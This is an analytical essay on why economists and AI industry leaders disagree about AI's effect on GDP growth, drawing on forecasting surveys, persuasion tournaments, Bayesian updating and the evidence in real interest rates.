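The GDP figures can't yet show that AI adds little where people use it. Anthropic's economists assume that in mid-2026 AI does or assists with about 1.4% of the economy's work. With Acemoglu's 27% labour saving, that would have raised TFP by about 0.2% in total, over several years. Amodei and Acemoglu should therefore both expect almost no visible effect on GDP so far. Ordinary growth in 2026 counts only against the forecast that AGI would already be here and that firms would adopt it at once.

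Long delays are part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. People can use a free chatbot at home without an employer's approval, yet half of users value theirs at about $11 a month or less. At work, the executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey say their gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. If AI could already do whole jobs reliably, cost cutting would probably be among the first things firms tried. Unlike a mathematical proof, most jobs consist of many tasks that depend on people, records and equipment the system can't reach. Most likely, then, present systems still fall short of what many jobs require, and firms have only begun to reorganise around what the systems can do.

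### Whether GDP could miss rapid growth

If the economy were growing at 10% a year but the statistics showed 2%, the gap would be 8% of GDP, or about $2.5 trillion, in the first year and more each year after that. Divided among the 115 million Americans who used AI in March 2026, the first year's gap would be about $1,800 a month per person, more than fourteen times the average value in the survey.

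A more careful estimate has to allow for quality. Korinek and McKelvey find that the price of AI output at a given level of performance falls by about 94% a year. Spending on AI computing grew 2.4-fold in 2025, but they estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew more than 21-fold. Conversable Economist (2026) explains that revenue stays modest because prices fall almost as fast as output rises. It compares AI with computers, whose price for given features fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018.

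The growth that the statistics miss depends on how much of GDP AI accounts for as well as on how fast it improves:

missed growth ≈ AI's share of GDP × ln(true growth factor ÷ recorded growth factor)

= 0.005 × ln(21 ÷ 2.4) ≈ 0.011

The 0.005 is the average of AI computing's share of GDP in 2024 and 2025. The result, 1.1 percentage points, is a generous upper limit. It assumes that official price indexes record none of the improvement, that progress on benchmarks is worth as much to customers as it appears to be, and that all AI output goes to final buyers. But most of that output is an intermediate input, whose benefits should appear in the output of the firms that buy it.

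GDP also misses much of the hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve. If firms had invested a dollar this way for every dollar spent on AI computing, for example, this hidden investment would have risen from 0.3% to 0.7% of GDP in 2025.

| What GDP leaves out | Growth missed per year |
|---|---|
| Value to consumers | 0.2 points |
| Better and cheaper AI | up to 1.1 points |
| Hidden investment by firms | 0.4 points |
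| Total, ignoring any overlap | up to 1.7 points |

Adding this to the official baseline of 2% gives true growth of just under 4%. Mismeasurement could therefore hide growth close to what Moll and Imas expect if every assumption pushed the estimate in the same direction, but not the 10–15% that Amodei has described.

That may not stay true. If AI output that goes to final buyers reached 5% of GDP and kept improving at the same pace, the formula would give nearly 11 points of missed growth a year. Statisticians would then have to decide how much of a 21-fold improvement is worth anything to buyers, and Korinek and McKelvey admit that nobody knows how well benchmark scores track economic value. Philip Trammell, an economist, thinks that omissions such as free goods and work at home are fixable in principle, and that new products are the harder problem. *The ambiguous effect of full automation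 + new goods on GDP growth* argues that GDP works best over short periods, when the range of goods on sale hardly changes, and that its link with prosperity over longer periods is an observed regularity with little theory behind it. If that is right, GDP will be a less reliable guide to AI's effects by 2040 than it is in 2026.

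## What forecasters expect when they assume the same AI progress

The economist Tom Cunningham thinks the two sides differ mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, and less because they disagree about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people. He wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, an economist who became convinced that AGI would arrive by 2030 should raise a forecast of 2.5% growth to something near Amodei's 10–15%. By contrast, Coey thinks economists forecast slow growth largely because they take weak links seriously, so news about AI's abilities would not change their minds much.

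Most published forecasts rest on a single view of AI, so they can't be used to compare what forecasters expect when they assume the same AI progress. Acemoglu's estimate, for example, covers the AI of 2023, and we can't tell from it what he would expect from AGI. To find out, Karger and colleagues asked the same people to forecast growth under each of their three scenarios.

### The scenarios and the forecasts

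Sixty-nine economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers at American think tanks. The survey took about eight hours, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

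| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloads dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days; runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells; drives taxis anywhere people can | 47.4% |
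| Rapid | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks; cuts years of research to months or days; outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals; helps in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The rapid scenario would meet most definitions of AGI. It goes further than Amodei's "powerful AI" in one respect, because it includes robots, while powerful AI only has to work through a computer.

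The groups had similar expectations of the technology. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, and AI experts 62%. Even the AI experts gave rapid progress only a 16% chance. If Amodei and Hassabis have something like the rapid scenario in mind, they expect much faster progress than most people working in or around their industry.

The table below gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth. The survey's figures for 2030 and 2050 are averages over the five years before each date.

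| Group | 2025–29, overall forecast | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall forecast | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even when economists assume that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030, they expect growth well below 10%. Under that assumption, their growth forecast for the late 2040s is one percentage point higher than their overall forecast. On these forecasts, rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger. That growth rate is still closer to the boom after the Second World War than to anything company leaders have described.

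Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. If progress is rapid, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% a year in the late 2040s, while a quarter of the economists expected at least 4.5%. Economists were also very unsure about growth in this scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%.

Kevin Bryan, one of the survey's authors, told the podcast Justified Posteriors that Acemoglu would be at about the 1st percentile of the sample and Amodei at about the 99th. Public debate between the two therefore makes their professions look further apart than they are.

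### Why economists expect so little from rapid progress

Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth from transformative technology was slow and uneven adoption, and many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Karger and colleagues report that economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build data centres and power stations. Others pointed to trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

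Several of these reasons explain low growth in general better than they explain the small effect of rapid AI progress. An ageing population, for example, slows growth whether AI improves quickly or not, so it does little to explain why economists expect growth in the late 2040s to be only 3.5% after rapid progress, compared with 2.0% after slow progress.

Delay is a good explanation for the 2025–29 forecasts but a weaker one for the 2040s, when firms would have had AGI for fifteen years or more. The economists expected firms to use it, predicting that generative AI would assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 8% and 25% if progress is slow.

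People leaving the workforce account for some of the missing growth. With rapid progress, economists expect labour productivity to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, twice as fast as with slow progress. But they expect only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, instead of about 59%. That reduces growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over 25 years.

The rest depends on how much cheaper than a person AI becomes. The economists' growth forecasts imply that the economy of 2050 would be about 40% larger after rapid progress than after slow progress, assuming that growth changes steadily between the two forecast periods. By the ceiling formula for weak links, with σ at 0.3 and displaced workers finding other jobs, AI could produce that gain by making about a fifth of today's work free. That seems easy to achieve for AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

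But the scenarios require AI only to match people's cost, not to be free. Suppose that machines then become cheaper relative to people at about the minimum pace that Jones and Tonetti found in past automation. After twenty years, a task would cost 45% less with a machine than with a person. If AI did 62% of work with that saving, Acemoglu's formula would give a TFP gain of about 15% (0.62 × 0.45 × 0.535), and a GDP gain of about 26% after investment had caught up.

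Under those assumptions, the economists' 40% is a high estimate. If AI instead comes to cost a tenth as much as people soon after matching their performance, as it already does for the first review of a contract, the economists' forecasts look much too low. Robots are less likely to become that cheap so quickly, because someone has to build and maintain each one.

A low forecast can also reflect fear of powerful AI rather than doubt about it. One economist wrote that people might lose control of AI, which could destroy most of civilisation and bring growth down to zero. Bryan said that a couple of respondents forecast zero GDP for similar reasons, and Seth Benzell, an economist who co-hosts the podcast, said he had allowed for a higher chance of war. But Bryan also finds it hard to defend a forecast of 1% growth in 2050 if robots are cheap and capable, because he can hardly write down a model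 with bottlenecks strong enough to hold growth that low. One explanation he offers is that governments might ban the robots.

The fifth of respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts more often expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, since it might not include economic activity in space.

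### Splitting the variation into uncertainty and disagreement

To test Cunningham's claim, Karger and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the forecasts comes from disagreement about AI's progress and how much from disagreement about its effects. Variance is a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average.

Each person gave a low, a middle and a high forecast for growth, with a 10% chance that it would be below the low figure and a 10% chance that it would be above the high one. People did this for their overall view and again for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of forecasts. They had no low and high forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two and worked out what each person must believe about the merged scenario for their other answers to be consistent.

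Now imagine picking a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's curve. The growth rate varies for four reasons, and their contributions add up to the total variance:

| Source of variance in GDP forecasts | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
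| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will come | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will come | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow, even when told how capable AI will be. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4% of the variance in the 2030 forecasts, and nearly all of it is about growth within a scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham's view, that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI will do to the economy.

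Disagreement between economists about which AI scenario will come accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes about 5% to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that 5% is each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario.

Karger and colleagues use two invented forecasters to show that the method can detect when disagreement about AI matters to growth forecasts. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of 2% to 2.4%. In this example, disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3%.

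### Whether the result refutes Cunningham

The invented forecasters also show why the real figure is so small. Both of them expect rapid progress to add several points to growth, so it matters a great deal how likely they think it is. In the survey's calculation, the contribution from disagreement about which scenario will come is:

(extra growth that the group expects from rapid progress)² × variance of the probabilities that its members give to rapid progress

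The economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would add just under one percentage point to growth for 2025–29. With an effect that small, even strong disagreement about AI progress could not move the growth forecasts far. If half of the economists had been certain that progress would be rapid and the other half certain that it wouldn't, with everything else unchanged, disagreement about which scenario will happen would still have made up only about 10% of the variance, less than disagreement about growth within a scenario. The actual share of 0.3% therefore mainly reflects the economists' shared belief that AI progress won't change growth much, and doesn't show that they agree about how fast AI will progress.

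Company leaders don't share that belief, and the calculation doesn't include them. An economist with roughly the survey's average views gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects it to bring 3.3% growth. An imaginary company leader gives it a 90% chance and expects 10%. Both expect 2.4% growth if progress isn't rapid. The table shows how the overall forecast changes with each combination of their views.

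| | Rapid progress brings 3.3% growth | Rapid progress brings 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14% chance of rapid progress | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 90% chance of rapid progress | 3.2% | 9.2% |

If the economist adopts only the leader's view of AI, the forecast rises by 0.7 points, compared with 0.9 points for adopting only the leader's view of its effects and 6.7 points for adopting both. Most of the gap depends on the two views together, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

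Cunningham's explanation fits someone who already accepts the leader's view of AI's economic effects, and whose growth forecast therefore rises from 3.5% to 9.2% as rapid progress becomes more likely. Karger and colleagues' explanation fits someone who accepts the economists' view of those effects. Their survey does rule out a strong version of Cunningham's claim, in which economists would forecast double-digit growth if they believed in AGI, because most economists forecast lower growth even when they assume AGI.

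Bryan saw something similar at a meeting in an AI laboratory, where computer scientists asked a group of economists how much AI would add to productivity in the short run. The economists said at most about one point a year through 2030. When the scientists asked why so little, the economists said they accepted the laboratory's technical forecasts but expected bottlenecks and slow adoption to hold back the effects.

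Disagreement about growth within a scenario also includes different views about recessions, immigration and trade, which would exist without AI. About two-thirds of the economists' 16.1% comes from the merged slow and moderate scenario, and one-third from the rapid one. The survey's abstract attributes the disagreement to the effects of "highly capable AI systems". That explanation fits the rapid scenario better than the merged one. Economists' central forecasts for 2025–29 differ more when they assume rapid progress, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points against 0.5 otherwise, but rapid progress gets little weight in the total because economists think it unlikely.

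Merging the slow and moderate scenarios causes a smaller problem. Two people who expect slow and moderate progress respectively disagree about AI's capabilities, but the calculation counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. Economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Given how widely their scenario probabilities vary, keeping the scenarios separate would probably reclassify one or two points of the 16.1%, and disagreement about growth within a scenario would still be much larger.

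Two technical choices may also matter because they could hide the views of some of the people who expect AI to change the economy most. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% in the combined distributions to stop a few outliers from dominating, so forecasts in Amodei's range count as 10%. They also removed answers for which no consistent slow or moderate forecast existed, which tends to happen when a person thinks rapid progress is likely but gives a narrow range for overall growth. They removed 7% of economists' 2030 growth forecasts and 22% of AI experts'.

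### What the forecasters may have had in mind

Two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine AI with different capabilities. The scenario covers both software and robots and has no upper limit, so one person may imagine AI that barely meets its requirements and another may imagine AI that far exceeds them. Karger and colleagues accept that some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore come from different assumptions about what the AI can do.

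They think the effect is small because the written answers departed from the scenario in a fairly consistent way, mostly by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That is a good reply to the worry about disagreement, but if many forecasters assumed weaker robots than the scenario describes, their 3.3% and 3.5% are forecasts for a less automated economy. The difference could be large, because physical work is one of the main weak links.

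The survey's rapid scenario may also assume less AI progress than company leaders expect. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes its speed and the number of copies, while the survey describes what AI can do without specifying how much of it there is. Karger and colleagues say that even this scenario may not capture the most extreme beliefs in the industry. They also note that their AI experts, who partly represent the industry's view, still forecast less growth than some prominent people in the industry do.

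Seeing a chart of past growth while entering their forecasts may have lowered respondents' answers. Karger and colleagues suggest that some may have stayed too close to the usual 2%. But the chart can't explain why AI experts expected 5.3% growth and economists expected 3.5%, since both groups saw it.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 121, or about 2.5%, are in the final sample. Only two of the 121 came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented regions and levels of experience, the results hardly changed.

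Reweighting can't correct for a difference in interest. Andrey Fradkin, the podcast's other host, took part in the surveys and suspects that sceptics such as Acemoglu are less likely to. Bryan replied that the selection rules are public and that many economists who publish on AI are sceptical, but he agreed that self-selection is a problem. If sceptics did decline to take part, economists as a whole expect less from AI than the survey suggests. The AI company employees surveyed were mostly researchers and engineers, so their answers are weak evidence of what executives believe.

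### How far rapid progress moves economists towards 10%

For 2025–29, assuming rapid progress raises the economists' median forecast from 2.5% to 3.3%. The distance from 2.5% to 10%, the bottom of the range that Moll and Imas quote from Amodei, is 7.5 points:

(3.3 − 2.5) ÷ (10 − 2.5) ≈ 0.11

Agreeing about AI's progress therefore closes about a tenth of the gap. That share is measured from the economists' overall forecast, which already allows for some chance of rapid progress. Measured from their 2.0% forecast for slow progress, the share is 16%. For AI experts, the share measured from their overall forecast is 16% in 2025–29 and a third in the late 2040s.

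These fractions are less informative than they look because the growth forecasts cover 2025–29, while AI reaches the rapid scenario's abilities only by the end of 2030. Most of the growth would therefore come before AI could do everything the scenario describes. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which growth exceeds 15% in the final year, growth would average about 7.6% over those five years. The assumption of rapid progress closes about a sixth of the gap to that average.

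The forecasts for 2045–49 avoid this problem but may come too late. Amodei probably has the early 2030s in mind, and the survey didn't ask about the years between 2030 and 2044. In the earlier example, where AGI doubles output over ten years, growth is 9.2% in that decade and 2.1% in the next. If that decade began in 2030, most of the boom would fall between the survey's two periods, so someone who expected the boom could still forecast ordinary growth in both.

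Most of the economists probably didn't expect a boom in between, since many cited delays lasting decades, but the survey can't rule it out. Karger and colleagues' estimate that the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger assumes that growth changes smoothly over the missing years.

Another difference is that Amodei described what AI could do to growth, while the survey asked for a median, the figure that growth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A forecaster whose median is 3.5% can still see a real chance of 10% growth. Assuming rapid AI progress, at least a quarter of economists saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s. An economist in that group could agree with Amodei that such growth is possible without expecting it.

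### Later surveys from the same institute

The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the survey's authors work, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as tracking what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the main survey's questions. Respondents included 54 economists, 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists, a group the main survey did not include.

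| Group | Median chance of rapid progress, main survey | Median chance, LEAP | Growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid, main survey | Growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 15% | – | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| General public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

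The LEAP economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as those in the main survey did, but both groups' overall growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5%. This is expected if rapid progress adds about a percentage point to growth, because making it ten percentage points more likely then raises the overall forecast by only a tenth of a point. For the late 2040s, the LEAP economists' overall forecast was higher, at 3.0% instead of 2.5%. These results don't necessarily show whether opinion changed, because LEAP surveyed a different sample, mostly after the main survey.

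The computer scientists' forecasts are the clearest sign that the two professions disagree about economics. Computer scientists thought rapid AI progress slightly less likely than economists did. But when both groups assumed it would happen, the computer scientists expected growth of 5.0% in 2025–29, while the economists expected 3.0%. A quarter of the computer scientists expected at least 9.3%. Unless the computer scientists pictured much more powerful AI than the economists did, the two groups must disagree about how it would affect the economy.

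The probabilities in the main survey are based on respondents' predictions of which scenario a panel of experts would consider closest to reality, which may differ from the scenario they would choose themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct a misleading description of a similar question, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The growth forecasts that assume rapid progress don't depend on these probabilities, so they are more reliable evidence here.

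A later survey wave, from June and July 2026, asked about all advanced economies, not only the United States. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects these economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

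For emerging and developing economies, the same experts expect growth of close to 6% even with rapid AI progress, up from 4.4% in 2025. Some argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so poorer countries could no longer rely on it to grow. GATE's 30% world growth would require poorer countries to grow far faster than these experts expect.

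## Evidence from debates, bets and financial markets

If economists and technologists disagree only because they haven't heard each other's reasons, a long enough discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has paid people to hold such discussions.

### Paying the two sides to understand each other

In 2022 the institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Hadshar describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* how the tournament rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Teams wrote up their reasons, and good write-ups won prizes. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on long-run questions the tournament rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gave them a reason to learn the other side's best arguments.

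Superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that world output in any year before 2100 would be more than 15% above its previous yearly peak. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). After months of argument, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the AI experts' remained at 25%, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

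The 25% figure is shaky. Hadshar's tables give it for just five AI experts who also answered a survey after the tournament. In that survey, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy, and some of its answers were inconsistent. The 23 experts gave a 15% chance of such a year by 2070 but only 5% by 2100, even though the chance by the later date can't be lower. The tournament is decent evidence that superforecasters didn't move towards the AI experts, but it doesn't reliably show how far apart the two groups were.

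The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI read, wrote and argued on video calls. Participants put in 25 to 100 hours each (Asterisk gives 20 to 80), with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. They learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median forecast only rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the arguments weren't the reason.

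Those percentages are chances that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project didn't cover growth, so its results don't show that 80 hours of argument about GDP would fail too. But the disagreement resembled the one about growth. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

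The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, and AI's near-term economic effects were not among the strong candidates. The institute's new result in October 2026 is consistent with this. About 80% of each group it surveyed thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That answer is vague enough to fit growth of 2% or 5%. Still, if most people on every side expect little change by the end of 2030, the next few years won't do much to settle their argument.

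### Starting beliefs and weak evidence

Matt Clancy, the economist who debated Besiroglu in 2023 and wrote the Asterisk essay, thinks these attempts at persuasion failed because the arguments are weak, including those on his own side. His example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others. Readers learn which assumptions matter but not which are true, so they fall back on their earlier beliefs. Clancy thinks those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI.

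Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, makes the point precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. A 2.5% chance is odds of 1 to 39, and a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose both people see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Their odds rise to 3 to 39 and 3 to 3, which are probabilities of about 7% and 50%.

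| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Person who starts at 2.5% | Person who starts at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (evidence against) | 0.8% | 10% | 9 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 2.5% | 25% | 23 |
| 3 | 7% | 50% | 43 |
| 10 | 20% | 77% | 57 |
| 100 | 72% | 97% | 25 |

Both people are reasoning correctly and agree on how strong the evidence is. Yet moderate evidence for explosive growth widens the gap between their probability estimates in percentage points, and only very strong evidence narrows it. Beliefs can therefore move a lot without converging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and mid-2026, AI experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society.

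Different starting beliefs can't fully explain the tournament results, though. When the superforecasters lowered their probability of explosive growth from 5% to 2.5%, they treated what they had heard as evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of about a half. AI experts who read the evidence the same way would have dropped from 25% to about 14%, but they didn't drop at all. With so few AI experts, this may be noise. If it isn't, the two groups also disagreed about how strong the arguments were. The 2023 project found a similar disagreement, with the worried group more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

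### What strong evidence would look like

Evidence is strong when one side expects it and the other would be very surprised by it. Ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is weak evidence because both sides should have expected it. AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence about what AI can do, but they do little to change the mind of an economist who would forecast 3.3% growth even with AGI.

Several years of very fast productivity growth would be much better evidence. Suppose American labour productivity has a 40% chance of growing by more than 5% a year for three years running in the early 2030s if explosive growth is on the way, and a 1% chance if it isn't (both numbers are made up). If the boom comes, the ratio is 40, which takes the person at 2.5% to 51% and the person at 25% to 93%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.6, and they fall only to 1.5% and 17%. Someone who takes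 explosive growth seriously could therefore reasonably continue to do so after a disappointing decade.

The sceptics' case could be tested if, by 2032, AI agents do most contract review, programming and customer service without much checking, and robots work in ordinary warehouses and kitchens. If total factor productivity were still growing by 1% a year, slow adoption could no longer explain the low figure, and weak links would be a much more convincing explanation than they are now. Someone who expects 10% growth should find that result very surprising.

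### Incentives, training and track records

Each side can easily dismiss the other as biased. AI company leaders need to raise enormous sums, and it is easier to raise money for a technology that will transform the economy than for one that will add 1% to it. Economists have professional reasons for caution. Their data come from a century in which American growth stayed near 2%, and methods such as Hulten's theorem work best for small changes. Forecasting 2% along with everyone else also won't hurt an economist's reputation much if growth turns out to be 6%, but wrongly forecasting 15% may do lasting damage.

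These motives are real, but we can't tell from them which forecasts are wrong. A founder may have started an AI company because they sincerely believed AI would change everything, and even someone with no career to protect would naturally start a forecast from past growth.

People in the industry also see the part of the economy where AI helps most. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers think that about their own jobs. An engineer whose job has changed that much in two years could easily overestimate how fast a hospital will change, while a hospital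 manager who has seen AI do little besides tidy up notes could as easily underestimate future changes.

Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to share a rough idea of how automation affects jobs but differ over how much automation there will be. This gives some support to Cunningham's claim that the disagreement is about AI, though only limited support, because the question was about unemployment rather than growth and few of the respondents can have been economists.

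Technologists have the better track record at predicting what AI can do. By July 2025 AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) also finds that superforecasters were furthest behind over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts were also too slow, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What the leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so these findings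 favour his own view, though he also says his own forecasts were too slow.

Experts aren't always the best forecasters of their own field. In the same tournament, climate experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, which gives some support to the economists' habit of starting from past growth.

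None of this tests a growth forecast. A leader who correctly predicts what models will do next year has shown that they understand models, but nobody on either side has a record of predicting how AGI affects GDP, because there is no precedent. The institute also found no relation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, so identifying the best short-run forecasters wouldn't tell us whom to believe about 2050.

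### What interest rates imply

Investors have more money at stake than any survey respondent, and some economists think that bond prices already contain a forecast of AGI. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now. They would rather spend today, and firms want to borrow for investments that have become more profitable. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise. The Ramsey formula describes this for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

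real interest rate = ρ + γ × *g*

Here ρ (rho) is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ (gamma) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect 2% growth, the real rate is 3%. If they expect 10% growth, it is 11%. If γ is 2 instead, the two rates are 5% and 21%.

Expecting an AI catastrophe raises real interest rates, just as expecting an AI boom does. If people think there is a 1% chance each year that AI kills everyone, saving for old age is a little less worthwhile, and ρ rises by about one percentage point. So a low real rate is evidence that investors expect neither an AI boom nor an AI catastrophe soon.

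The best place to look is the yield on long-term inflation-protected Treasury bonds. Through most of 2025, the ten-year bonds yielded about 2% above inflation and the thirty-year bonds about 2.5%, both far below 11%. The ten-year yield was negative in 2021, but central banks then raised rates sharply to fight inflation, so the rise is hard to attribute to AI.

It would be a mistake to conclude that investors had ruled out explosive growth. A bond's price reflects every future that investors consider possible, and the slow ones count for more, because that is when people will most need the money. Suppose growth is 2% for five years and then, with probability *p*, jumps to 10% for the other 25 years of a thirty-year bond. Otherwise it stays at 2%. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the thirty-year rate is:

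1% − ln[(1 − *p*) × e^(−0.6) + *p* × e^(−2.6)] ÷ 30

The 0.6 and 2.6 are the total growth over thirty years in the slow and fast futures, measured in logarithms.

| Chance that growth jumps to 10% | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 9.7% |

A 20% chance of 25 years at 10% growth adds only about 0.6 percentage points. Even a 20% chance of infinite growth could add no more than 0.74 points (ln 1.25 ÷ 30). Nobody knows ρ and γ precisely enough to detect a difference that small. The 2025 yields are therefore good evidence that investors weren't confident of double-digit growth, but almost no evidence of whether they gave it a 2% or a 20% chance. The yields also don't suggest that investors were confident of slower but still fast growth, since certainty that growth would rise to 4.5% after five years would give a rate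 of about 5.1%.

There are other reasons to be careful with this test:

- The formula is about the consumption of the people who hold the bonds. If the gains from AI go mostly to the owners of a few companies, other savers may not expect to be richer at all.
- People who think that AI may take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down.
- New products could keep an extra dollar valuable even to rich people. Someone who expects to be able to buy twenty more years of healthy life in 2045 has a very good reason to save for it.
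- Investors may simply be wrong. A fund that bet on higher rates in 2026 because of AGI could lose money for years before anyone agreed with it, and most fund managers can't wait that long.

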